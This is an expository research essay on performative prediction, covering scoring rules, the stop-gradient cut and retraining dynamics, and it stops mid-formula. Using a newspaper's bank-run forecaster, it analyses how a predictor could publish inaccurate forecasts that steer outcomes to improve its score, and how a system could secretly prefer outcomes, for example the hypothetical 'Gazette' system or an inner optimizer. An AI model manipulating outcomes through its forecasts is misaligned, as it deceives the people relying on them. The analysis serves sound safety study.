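# Whether stop-gradient training makes a predictor indifferent to its own influence on outcomes

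## Forecasts that change outcomes, and the cut made by stop-gradient

Performative prediction is forecasting in which the forecast influences the event it concerns. For example, traffic forecasts affect traffic. A bank that rates a borrower as likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used the lending example to introduce the subject to machine learning. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I apologize" is performative because saying it performs the apology.

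A system that learns from outcomes it has helped produce could learn to report accurately what will happen once its forecast is published, or it could learn to publish whatever forecast makes events easy to predict. Which of these it learns depends a good deal on how its training uses the stop-gradient.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with the following case. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, a run then happens with probability

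f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The function f is the influence map: it takes a published forecast and returns the true probability of the event after publication.

| Published forecast p | Probability of a run after publication, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Publishing a forecast usually makes it inaccurate. If the newspaper prints 30%, depositors are calmer than the forecast implies and the real risk is 24.6%. If it prints 80%, they are slightly more nervous than the forecast implies, and the real risk is slightly above 80%. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the risk that results from printing them. A forecast that does this, so that p = f(p), is called a fixed point, or a self-consistent forecast. Since there are three, the system can't find a single correct probability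 of a run by studying the bank's accounts more closely, and the newspaper's choice among them affects how likely a run is.

Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honest forecasting because readers can plan around a forecast that stays accurate after they have read it. This standard gives no reason to choose 10% over 90%, since both are equally accurate, but the depositors would much prefer 10%.

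Influence maps also take other shapes. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) retells a case from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, and the glut never comes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. When the first predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital, the warning prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient away. When the second predicts that a patient will probably die, the warning can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

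Sometimes no fixed point exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. They assume that distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does. Any forecast above one half then prevents the wave, and any other forecast guarantees it, so no forecast is right. Whether a fixed point exists, and whether retraining finds it, depends on the shape of f.

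### Scoring a forecast that has effects

Anyone who wants to train or pay a forecaster has to score its forecasts against what happened. A scoring rule S(p, y) gives a number to the forecast p once the outcome y is in, with y = 1 if the event occurred and y = 0 if it did not. Higher is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that the event has probability q can expect no better score than the one it gets by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule is

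S(p, y) = −(p − y)².

Oesterheld and colleagues write it in a form that also covers more than two outcomes: twice the probability placed on what occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With two outcomes that comes to 1 − 2(p − y)², which ranks forecasts in the same order. If the event has probability q, the average score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

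The term −(p − q)² penalises the distance between forecast and truth and is zero only when p = q. The term −q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the event is. It is lowest at q = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain either way. For an event with probability 0.3, an honest report scores −0.21 on average and a report of 0.5 scores −0.25.

The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what occurred. The negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text.

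All of this treats q as fixed. Boeken and colleagues observe that most of the literature on scoring rules does the same, and that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster has no influence over the event. Once a forecast has influence, f(p) replaces q, and the uncertainty term becomes −f(p)(1 − f(p)), which depends on the forecast. A forecaster could therefore improve its expected score by shifting its report in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable, even though the report becomes somewhat less accurate.

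When a forecast affects its outcome, two standards of success can differ. Let S(p, q) be the average score of forecast p when the event has probability q. A forecast is performatively optimal if it achieves the highest S(p, f(p)) of all forecasts, which counts each forecast's effect on the outcome. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it achieves the highest S(p, f(p*)), where the event's probability is fixed at the value p* produces. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning p* = f(p*), because f(p*) is the only best report when the probability is fixed at f(p*).

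Perdomo and colleagues defined both standards for whole models whose deployment changes the distribution of the data they receive, and illustrated the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version with numbers filled in, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5) after a forecast of p. The only stable forecast is 75%, and it is accurate. The optimal forecast under the quadratic rule is about 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only about 76.7% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to about 0.1833 because it makes the coin a little more lopsided.

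Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not fix this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every such rule, there are influence maps with a single fixed point under which some inaccurate forecast scores better than the accurate one.

Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, stability is a property of one model, so one can check it by refitting on the outcomes that the model induced and seeing whether the same model results. Certifying optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each evaluated on the outcomes that it would have induced.

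### What the stop-gradient does

A neural network computes its forecast from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually adjust the weights by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that is low when performance is good, such as the negative of a score. For each weight, the software calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The software then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times on new examples. To calculate the gradient, it records the operations that led from the weights to the loss in a computation graph, then traces effects back through the graph. If the loss also depends on the weights in a way the graph leaves out, that dependence does not affect the update.

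A stop-gradient deliberately removes a dependence from the record. In JAX, a machine-learning library, the function stop_gradient returns its input unchanged, but the library treats the result as a constant when it differentiates. In the documentation's example, the square of x at x = 3 has the value 9 and the gradient 6. With stop_gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the gradient is 0. In PyTorch, another widely used library, *torch.Tensor.detach* does the same by returning a tensor (an array of numbers) with the same contents but no connection to the graph.

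Stop-gradient is mathematically odd, because no function equals its input everywhere and also has zero slope everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a notational convention and write it as ⊥. Training with stop-gradient follows the gradient of S(p, ⊥f(p)) rather than that of S(p, f(p)).

Stop-gradient can reverse part of an update as well as shrink it. JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* gives a small example in which a program learns to predict reward from its own later predictions, so the learning target depends on the same three weights as the prediction. The prediction is −0.1 and the target is 1.1. With the target held constant, the three weights change in the proportions 1.2, 2.4 and −1.2, which raises the prediction towards the target. If the gradient also runs through the target, the proportions are −1.2, 1.2 and −1.2. The first weight now moves the opposite way because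 part of the update lowers the target towards the prediction. Similarly, a forecaster that makes an event more predictable changes the outcome to fit its prediction.

The cut occurs even if the newspaper's developers never write stop_gradient. In supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, a label is a number in a file, here 1 if the bank suffered a run and 0 if it did not. The printed forecast affected that number by worrying depositors, but those events are not in the computation graph. The software therefore computes how the score would have changed if the forecast had been different and the outcome the same. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this update, averaged over the outcomes that may follow a forecast, is exactly the gradient of the stop-gradient objective.

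An explicit stop-gradient matters where the program itself calculates the outcome from the forecast, for example when developers train against a simulated public whose reactions they have written as differentiable code. The computation graph then includes the path through f, so gradients flow along it unless the developers cut it.

Stop-gradient changes only what each gradient step includes. It does not change f, so the published forecast influences depositors as much as before. It does not change the loss either, so the recorded score still reflects outcomes that the forecast helped to produce.

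### Data from before the forecasts and data from after

How much the cut matters depends on where the outcomes come from. Suppose first that the developers train on an archive of past banks, with the facts known about each at the time and whether it failed. The system's forecasts had no influence on these outcomes, so f is flat, and S(p, f(p)) and S(p, ⊥f(p)) have the same gradient. Supervised learning normally assumes this setting, with examples drawn from a fixed distribution.

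Such training does not determine how the model will behave later, when the newspaper begins to publish its output and f is no longer flat. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system trained this way might learn a good model of the world, and might learn to match its forecasts to that model, without learning to optimise outcomes through its forecasts, because that skill would not have improved its score on the archive. If the system also understands that readers will react, its forecast and its expectation of the outcome have to adjust to each other, and they settle only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson add that what happens depends on the kind of cognition the system has acquired. Their argument shows where such a process can settle, but not that training on an archive produces one.

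Suppose instead that the newspaper publishes its forecasts, waits to see what happens to each bank, and trains on the results. Each outcome is now drawn from f(p), where p is the printed forecast. The average update moves the forecast towards the frequency that followed its publication, but stop-gradient removes the term for how a different forecast would have changed that frequency. The developers may update after every outcome or refit on a batch, and the refitted model then influences the outcomes in the next batch. Fybish and Susnjak describe this loop in medicine, where a prognosis can bring about the death that later enters the training data as confirmation.

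The effects of a forecast may take a long time to observe. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic settles within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas a lender may wait years to learn which loans went bad.

Real projects often mix the two situations. An archive of bank failures may include banks whose fate depended partly on a newspaper's earlier forecast. A developer can also keep the data fixed within each training run but let one predictor's outputs affect the data used to train the next. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) forbid any feedback from a predictor's published outputs into its own training run, but allow the observed consequences to enter a larger dataset for a later run as ordinary observations.

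### Three things that "indifferent" may describe

Stop-gradient is meant to make a predictor indifferent to its own influence, so that it makes forecasts without preferring any of the outcomes they bring about. People claim this indifference for the training signal, the outputs and the model's reasoning. These claims need separate evidence, and whether stop-gradient produces indifference has to be answered separately for each.

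The training signal is indifferent if no update rewards the weights for a forecast's effect on the outcome. This is a property of the training procedure, and in principle anyone with the code and the data pipeline can check it. Stop-gradient makes it true of each gradient step, but it may not be true of the other ways developers choose one model over another.

The outputs are indifferent if the forecasts, taken together, do not favour particular outcomes beyond what the evidence supports. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a forecaster that always published the fixed point closest to certainty would be right every time and still push the world towards lopsided outcomes.

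Bengio and colleagues formalise this idea as consequence-invariance. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same whenever its questions are changed by swapping two possible futures that share the same past and that its prior, its starting assignment of probabilities, rates as equally likely. For example, if two new songs have equal prospects and a published forecast would make either one a hit, an invariant predictor cannot favour one over the other, even though a forecast favouring either song would come true.

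They define the property separately for the predictor, the training objective and the training process. An objective has it if swapping futures never changes the value it assigns to a predictor, and a process has it if the swap leaves the probabilities of its updates unchanged. They require it only of the objective and the process. They say that requiring it of the predictor throughout training would be too much, because a model that is still learning makes lopsided mistakes. A predictor can have the property trivially, by giving the same answer to every question.

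This definition covers only which answers go with which questions, not the computation that produces them. A model's reasoning is indifferent if the model arrives at a forecast without giving any weight to which outcome the forecast would bring about. Bengio and colleagues treat the danger here as a separate objection to their design, which is that training may produce an inner optimizer, a model that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal, possibly one that the training objective never rewarded. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly warn, about their own account of training, that a model may optimize something else on new questions even if training set the right incentives on the old ones.

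Suppose two newspapers, the Herald and the Gazette, use forecasting systems trained with stop-gradient, and both print a 10% chance that the same bank will fail. The Herald's system started from a low figure because most banks are sound, estimated how readers would respond, and adjusted its forecast until it was consistent with that response. The Gazette's system identified all three self-consistent forecasts and chose 10% because it calculated that the bank was most likely to survive if the paper printed that figure. Since the two systems had the same kind of training signal and gave the same output, an investigator could tell them apart only by examining how each reached its figure, or by asking both enough further questions to reveal the preference of the Gazette's system.

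## What the cut removes from the gradient

The gradient of the newspaper's expected score has two terms. One comes from changing the forecast while the outcome stays fixed. The other comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome, and stop-gradient deletes it.

The quadratic rule makes both terms easy to write down. In the form that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the expected score is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

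If q stays put and p rises slightly, the score changes at the rate 4(q − p). If p stays put and q rises slightly, the score changes at the rate 4p − 2. After publication q equals f(p), so raising p also changes q, at the rate f′(p), which is the slope of the influence map. A slope of 0.5 means that raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by about five. Adding the two effects gives the full gradient:

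d/dp S(p, f(p)) = 4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p).

The accuracy term, 4(f(p) − p), is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so following it moves the forecast towards the true probability. The influence term, (4p − 2)f′(p), depends on which side of 50% the forecast is on, because a forecast above 50% scores better if the event becomes more likely and one below 50% scores better if it becomes less likely. Following the influence term therefore moves the forecast in whichever direction raises the event's true probability in the first case and lowers it in the second.

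Stop-gradient leaves only the accuracy term, which is zero exactly when f(p) = p. Training with the cut can therefore come to rest at any fixed point of f, but not at an inaccurate forecast.

Other proper scoring rules have the same structure. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the full gradient is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p),

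and that the cut deletes g(p)f′(p). For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p), so g(p) = 4p − 2 and g′(p) = 4. The remaining term vanishes only at fixed points as long as g′(p) is above zero everywhere, which is slightly more than strict propriety guarantees. The rule with G(p) = (p − ½)⁴ is strictly proper, but its g′ is zero at 50%, so training with the cut could stall there however wrong a forecast of 50% was.

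In a neural network, the same weights produce the forecasts for many banks, so the accuracy terms for different banks can cancel in the gradient even when none of them is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that machine learning generally can't assume a model flexible enough to be right about every case. The result that only fixed points survive holds for a forecaster that can adjust each forecast separately.

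### The bank run in numbers

The table applies the formula to the bank-run example. The gradient columns give the change in score per unit of p, so a gradient of 1 means raising the forecast by one percentage point adds about 0.01 to the score.

| Published forecast | True probability | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | +0.324 | +0.070 | +0.394 | 0.838 |
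| 3.1% | 8.2% | +0.205 | −0.205 | 0 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | −0.640 | −0.640 | 0.820 |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.216 | −0.800 | −1.016 | 0.623 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | +0.490 | +0.490 | 0.520 |
| 80% | 82.1% | +0.084 | +1.110 | +1.194 | 0.705 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | +1.024 | +1.024 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.216 | +0.530 | +0.314 | 0.892 |

At each of the three fixed points the accuracy term is zero but the full gradient is not, so training without the cut would move the newspaper away from every accurate forecast it could print. Starting from 90%, the forecast would rise to 100%, where the gradient is still positive but the probability can go no higher. A forecast of 100% scores 0.892, the best score any forecast can get, and leads to a 94.6% chance of a run.

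Gradient ascent on the full score would lower a 10% forecast to a second, local optimum at about 3.1%, where the pull towards the truth exactly balances the gain from calming depositors. There the newspaper announces a 3.1% risk when the real risk is about 8.2%, and scores 0.844, compared with 0.820 for an honest 10%. Gradient ascent leads to 3.1% from any starting forecast below about 51.6%, and to 100% from any higher one.

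The logarithmic rule changes these figures, but the optimal forecasts still don't match the true probabilities. Under that rule a forecast of 100% risks an infinitely bad score, so the best forecast is about 97.3%, where the true probability is about 93.7%. The lower optimum is about 5.5%, where the true probability is about 8.6%.

### How inaccurate the optimal forecast is

As is typical, no fixed point in the bank run is optimal. The full gradient is zero at any optimum strictly between 0% and 100%, and the accuracy term is zero at any fixed point, so a forecast in that range can be both a fixed point and optimal only if the influence term is also zero there. Under the quadratic rule, this requires the fixed point to be at exactly 50% or the influence map f to be exactly flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and spread-out family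 of functions, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Their theorem excludes forecasts of 0% and 100%, because a forecast of certainty that makes itself come true earns a perfect score.

Setting the full gradient to zero also shows how large the error is. For the quadratic rule it gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½)f′(p).

The optimal forecast is further from the truth when it is more extreme and when the public reacts more strongly. If the slope of f is at most L in absolute value, the error is at most L/2, even when the optimum is 0% or 100%. For the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes, in which the error depends on the slope of f and on how steep G is relative to its curvature.

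A small error doesn't imply that the forecast is near a fixed point. When L is below 1, there is a single fixed point, and its distance from the optimal forecast is at most the forecast's error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. In one of the paper's constructions, the true probability is 2.4% after a forecast of 0%, rises by 0.97 points for each point of forecast until it reaches 80%, and then stays at 80%. The only fixed point is 80%, which scores 0.68 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0% scores 0.952 and is wrong by only 2.4 points, but it lowers the event's probability from 80% to 2.4%.

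With two outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K at every p, and the error of the optimal forecast is at most L/K. But the penalty for a mistake of a given size then grows exponentially with the forecast probability. With L = 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, K is 100, and a mistake made when the true probability is two-thirds is penalized about 17 million times as heavily as the same mistake at one-half. A model trained with such a rule might learn very little about probabilities near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

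The exponential rule also favours some fixed points over others. G rises with p, so the highest fixed point scores best, which in the newspaper example is a 90% chance of a run. Applying the rule to the probability that the bank survives would instead favour a 10% chance of a run. Because G is convex for every proper rule, an optimiser restricted to accurate forecasts would always score better at one of the two outer fixed points than at the 60% between them.

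With three or more outcomes, no rule achieves arbitrary accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues picture the possible forecasts as points in a triangle, with G as a curved surface above it. Accurate forecasts along a contour line of the surface all score the same. On some stretch of a contour, the uphill direction hardly changes from point to point, so a forecaster loses little by misreporting sideways along it. Oesterheld and colleagues then construct an influence map in which such a misreport moves the true probabilities uphill, and the forecaster gains more from this movement than it loses in accuracy. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie along a line, so there is no sideways direction in which to misreport.

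The theorem establishes little about how large the error must be. For weak influence, the unavoidable error in the proof is only about 1.3% of L. The simulations give a better idea of how large errors can get, though only in toy worlds.

For two outcomes, they used straight-line influence maps with slopes between 0 and 1. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the worst error matched their theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, the error fell because f was approaching a map under which every forecast is accurate. Under the quadratic rule, once the slope reaches 0.5, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, except that all forecasts tie when the slope is exactly 0.5 and the fixed point is 50%. If the slope is 0.5 and the fixed point is 60%, for example, the best forecast is 100%, which makes the true probability 80%.

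For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear influence maps and kept the 948 runs that finished within 120 seconds. They measured inaccuracy by the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The average was 0.100 and the median 0.076. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an L2 distance of about 0.1. The average distance from the optimal forecast to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

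These errors correlated only loosely with the strength of the influence (0.31), and somewhat more strongly with the distance of the fixed point from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41). These figures come from random matrices, not a real public, so they are best taken as a sign that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

### The gap between stable and optimal models

Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with honesty, but most researchers who study performative prediction consider a firm or agency that wants a low loss after deployment, and ask how much more loss it incurs by settling for a stable model.

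Perdomo and colleagues proved a reassuring result. If θ_PS is the weights of any stable model and θ_PO the weights of any optimal one, then

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ.

ε measures how far the data shift when the weights change, L_z how fast the loss changes when the data shift, and γ how sharply the loss curves as a function of the weights. The stable and optimal models stay close when influence is weak and the loss is sharply curved. In the biased coin example, reducing the slope from 0.2 to 0.05 narrows the gap between the stable and optimal forecasts from 8.3 points to about 1.2.

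When the loss lacks enough curvature, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights. Oesterheld and colleagues object that in forecasting this would make the scoring rule improper, so it would stop rewarding honest forecasts, even for events they can't affect.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the right-hand side of the bound can be too large for the bound to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. Their abstract example can be read as a shop choosing how much stock to hold. Let θ be the stock, between 0 and 10, and z the demand. The loss is θ²/2 − θz. Suppose customers buy more when shelves are fuller, so that z = 0.75θ.

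If the shop treats demand as given, its best stock equals demand. Starting from 10 units, it sees demand of 7.5 and cuts its stock to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and so on towards zero. When the loss includes demand's response to the stock θ, it equals −0.25θ². It therefore rises from −25 to 0, the highest loss possible, so retraining converges smoothly on the worst choice. With room for 100 units, the gap between the worst and best losses would be 2,500, and Miller and colleagues can make it arbitrarily large by enlarging the range. In the original example, the bound places the stable and optimal stocks within 15 units of each other, although the whole range is only 10.

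This can happen even when the response isn't extreme. Let β measure how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change. In this example, retraining converges when ε is below γ/β, but the stable point is the worst one when ε is above γ/(2β). Miller and colleagues also prove that, under a further condition on how the data respond, the loss after deployment is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), so every local minimum is a global one. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes and a linear influence map, this threshold is a slope of 0.5, which is also where the optimal forecast jumps to certainty.

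More careful retraining does not close the gap, because the gap is between two different targets. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), which studies models built to withstand errors in their data, describes the gap as irreducible and independent of the algorithm. Reaching the optimum requires a method that restores the influence term.

### When a lower loss is manipulation

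The shop seems foolish to ignore its effect on demand, while the newspaper seems dishonest to exploit its effect on depositors. The difference lies in what the loss measures. Up to a constant factor, the shop's loss is the squared error of θ as a forecast of demand, minus a bonus for high demand:

θ²/2 − θz = (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2.

At zero stock the forecast is exact, since demand is also zero. The shop does badly only because it has lost the bonus. That bonus depends only on z, so it contributes nothing to the gradient when training treats z as a constant.

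The same method works on the newspaper's score if the developers add 0.1 whenever the bank survives. The rule remains strictly proper because, for a given outcome, the bonus is the same whatever the forecast, and the cut gradient doesn't change. But the uncut optimum switches from a forecast that causes a panic to one that prevents it, since announcing 100% now scores about 0.897 and announcing 3.1% scores about 0.936. Without the bonus, an accurate forecast gets the same quadratic score whether a run or survival is certain, though people rarely care only about how predictable the outcome is.

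Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the loss a new model would have on today's data from the further change in loss when deploying the model shifts the data. They call lowering the first learning, and lowering the loss by bringing about data that are easier to predict steering. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the same split to compare a firm that optimises for present conditions with one that also takes into account its power to change them. For example, a platform can learn what its customers like, or it can steer them towards liking what it predicts well.

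In the bank example, suppose the newspaper switches its forecast from 10% to 3.1%. The new forecast scores about 0.010 worse against the present risk of 10%, but the shift in depositors' behaviour then improves the score by 0.033. The switch improves the score overall only because of steering, and the same is true of a switch from 90% to 100%.

A large steering component does not prove manipulation. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 30%, observes runs 24.6% of the time, and prints 24.6% from then on. Matching the observed frequency better adds only about 0.006 to the score. The lower forecast also calms depositors, which reduces the risk to 19.5% and adds another 0.052. Most of the improvement comes from influence, although the newspaper is only correcting an error. A more useful test is whether the change would have improved the score if the outcomes had stayed as they were. The correction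 from 30% passes, but the switch from 10% to 3.1% fails. Stop-gradient training applies this test at each update.

Sometimes people want a prediction to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. But the districts would be unwise to train the predictor to lower its loss by influencing outcomes, because the loss would fall just as far if the pupils at risk became certain to drop out as if they became certain to graduate. They would do better to train the predictor for accuracy and decide separately how to use its forecasts.

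Kehrenberg and colleagues nevertheless think the optimal model is usually more desirable than the stable one, because its loss is lower. This argument is good when the loss represents something the deployer values and may legitimately pursue, as with the shop's sales. It is much weaker for a public forecast, because readers need to know the actual risk.

The lower optimum of the bank example is the hardest case for this view. If the newspaper announced 3.1%, the chance of a run would fall from 10% to 8.2%, so depositors as a group would be better off than under the honest forecast. But each depositor who relied on the figure would face more than two and a half times the reported risk.

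## When repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent forecast

Stop-gradient training can settle only at a fixed point of the influence map, but a fixed point may not exist, and training may not reach one that does. Social scientists debated whether such points exist long before computer scientists did. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, papers by Herbert Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct. Neither paper explained how to find such a forecast.

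### When a self-consistent forecast exists

For a yes-or-no event, a graph of the true probability f(p) against the forecast p shows that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever f is continuous. The curve can't lie below the diagonal f(p) = p at a forecast of 0%, or above it at 100%, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Every meeting point is a self-consistent forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of outcomes, again for continuous f, but it doesn't determine how many fixed points there are or give a method for finding one.

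Banach's theorem has a stronger assumption and a stronger conclusion. Suppose that, for some fixed L below 1, the distance between f(p) and f(p′) is always at most L times the distance between p and p′. Then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying f converges to it from any starting forecast. The bank-run map has three fixed points, so it does not satisfy this assumption.

Brouwer's argument fails if f jumps. In the Covid example, the probability of a wave drops from one to zero as the forecast passes one half, so the curve crosses the diagonal without touching it and no forecast is self-consistent. Upward jumps alone can't cause this. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must come down to the diagonal somewhere, and an upward jump can't carry it past.

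This matters because people often act on forecasts by applying a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, which help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff then graduate more often than pupils just above it. If the cutoff is 80%, and some pupils have a 90% chance of graduating with help and a 70% chance without it, no forecast for them is right. A forecast below 80% gets them help and raises their chance to 90%, while a forecast of 80% or more leaves it at 70%. Successful help makes f jump downwards at the cutoff, which can leave no self-consistent forecast. The self-fulfilling forecast of death that Fybish and Susnjak describe makes f jump upwards, so a self-consistent forecast always exists, though it may be one that leads to the patient's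 death.

For whole models, Perdomo and colleagues proved a counterpart of Brouwer's result. A stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the allowed weights form a closed and bounded set, and the rate at which the data shift as the weights change has some limit, however high. Strong influence therefore does not rule out a stable model, but it can stop retraining from finding one.

### From full retraining to single updates

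The simplest procedure is repeated risk minimization. The developers deploy a model with weights θ_t, collect the data that follow, fit the model that has the lowest loss on those data, and deploy that one next:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from D(θ_t),

where D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after the deployment of θ. For a newspaper that can set its forecast for one bank freely, this becomes very simple. The event now occurs with frequency f(p_t), and under any strictly proper rule the best report for that frequency is the frequency itself, so

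p_{t+1} = f(p_t).

The scoring rule drops out, and retraining amounts to applying f again and again, as in Banach's theorem.

Repeated gradient descent replaces the complete refit with one gradient step on the newest data. Under the quadratic rule the accuracy term is 4(f(p) − p), so a step with learning rate α moves the forecast a fraction s = 4α of the way towards the true probability:

p_{t+1} = p_t + s(f(p_t) − p_t).

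If a step would take the forecast outside the range from 0 to 1, the procedure sets it to the nearest endpoint. With s = 1, the procedure is the same as full retraining.

Both procedures assume that the developers can measure f(p_t) exactly, but usually they see only single outcomes. The stochastic version replaces f(p_t) with an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the forecast is 60%, the true probability after publication is 30%, and s is 0.1. The forecast rises to 64% if the event happens and falls to 54% if it does not. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 57%, the same as the noiseless step would give. If s stays constant, the forecast keeps fluctuating, so s has to shrink for the forecast to settle. If s is 1/t after the t-th outcome, the forecast is the average of all outcomes so far.

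Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave the first convergence guarantees for the stochastic version in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). They compared greedy deployment, which publishes the updated model after every observation, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates before publishing again. Both converge to a stable model under the conditions that Perdomo and colleagues had assumed for full retraining. With greedy deployment, the squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, the same rate as stochastic gradient descent when deployment has no influence. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong.

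Full retraining on finite batches has a much weaker guarantee. In the analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, the number of examples needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features, and the predictor's influence on outcomes has to be less than half the limit in the noiseless theorem.

### The condition for convergence

That theorem uses the same ε, β and γ as the comparison of stable and optimal models. The sensitivity ε now needs an exact definition: if the weights of two models differ by d, the distributions they induce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, the least amount of work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits changes in the loss's gradient, here for shifts in the weights as well as in the data, and the strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, over all weights and directions. Perdomo and colleagues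 proved that full retraining converges to a unique stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The ratio εβ/γ comes from comparing two models over one round of retraining. If their weights differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the average gradient at any given weights by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, that change moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. The refitted models therefore differ by at most εβ/γ times the original difference. When this factor is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

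For a single forecast under the quadratic rule, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that f never rises or falls faster than one point per point of forecast. Retraining settles faster the further the influence is below that limit. If f is a straight line with slope 0.5, each retraining halves the error, and six retrainings reduce an error of 40 points to less than one. With a slope of 0.95, it takes 72. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage, reports that the same parameter also determines whether valid coverage guarantees are achievable after retraining has settled.

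Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. Their counterexample without strong convexity is the most surprising, because it works however weak the influence is. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. The only stable choice is θ = 0. If training starts at θ = 0.2, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss rises with θ and the best choice on these data is −1. The outcome then turns negative, the best choice becomes 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. The loss is linear in θ, so whenever y is nonzero, the minimum is at an endpoint determined by the sign of y.

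Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can change the gradient abruptly and move the best model a long way. If ε reaches γ/β, refitting may no longer bring models closer together. For example, if the outcome is always the negative of the model's output, retraining under squared error flips the output between θ and −θ forever.

For repeated gradient descent, the theorem demands weaker influence still:

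ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)),

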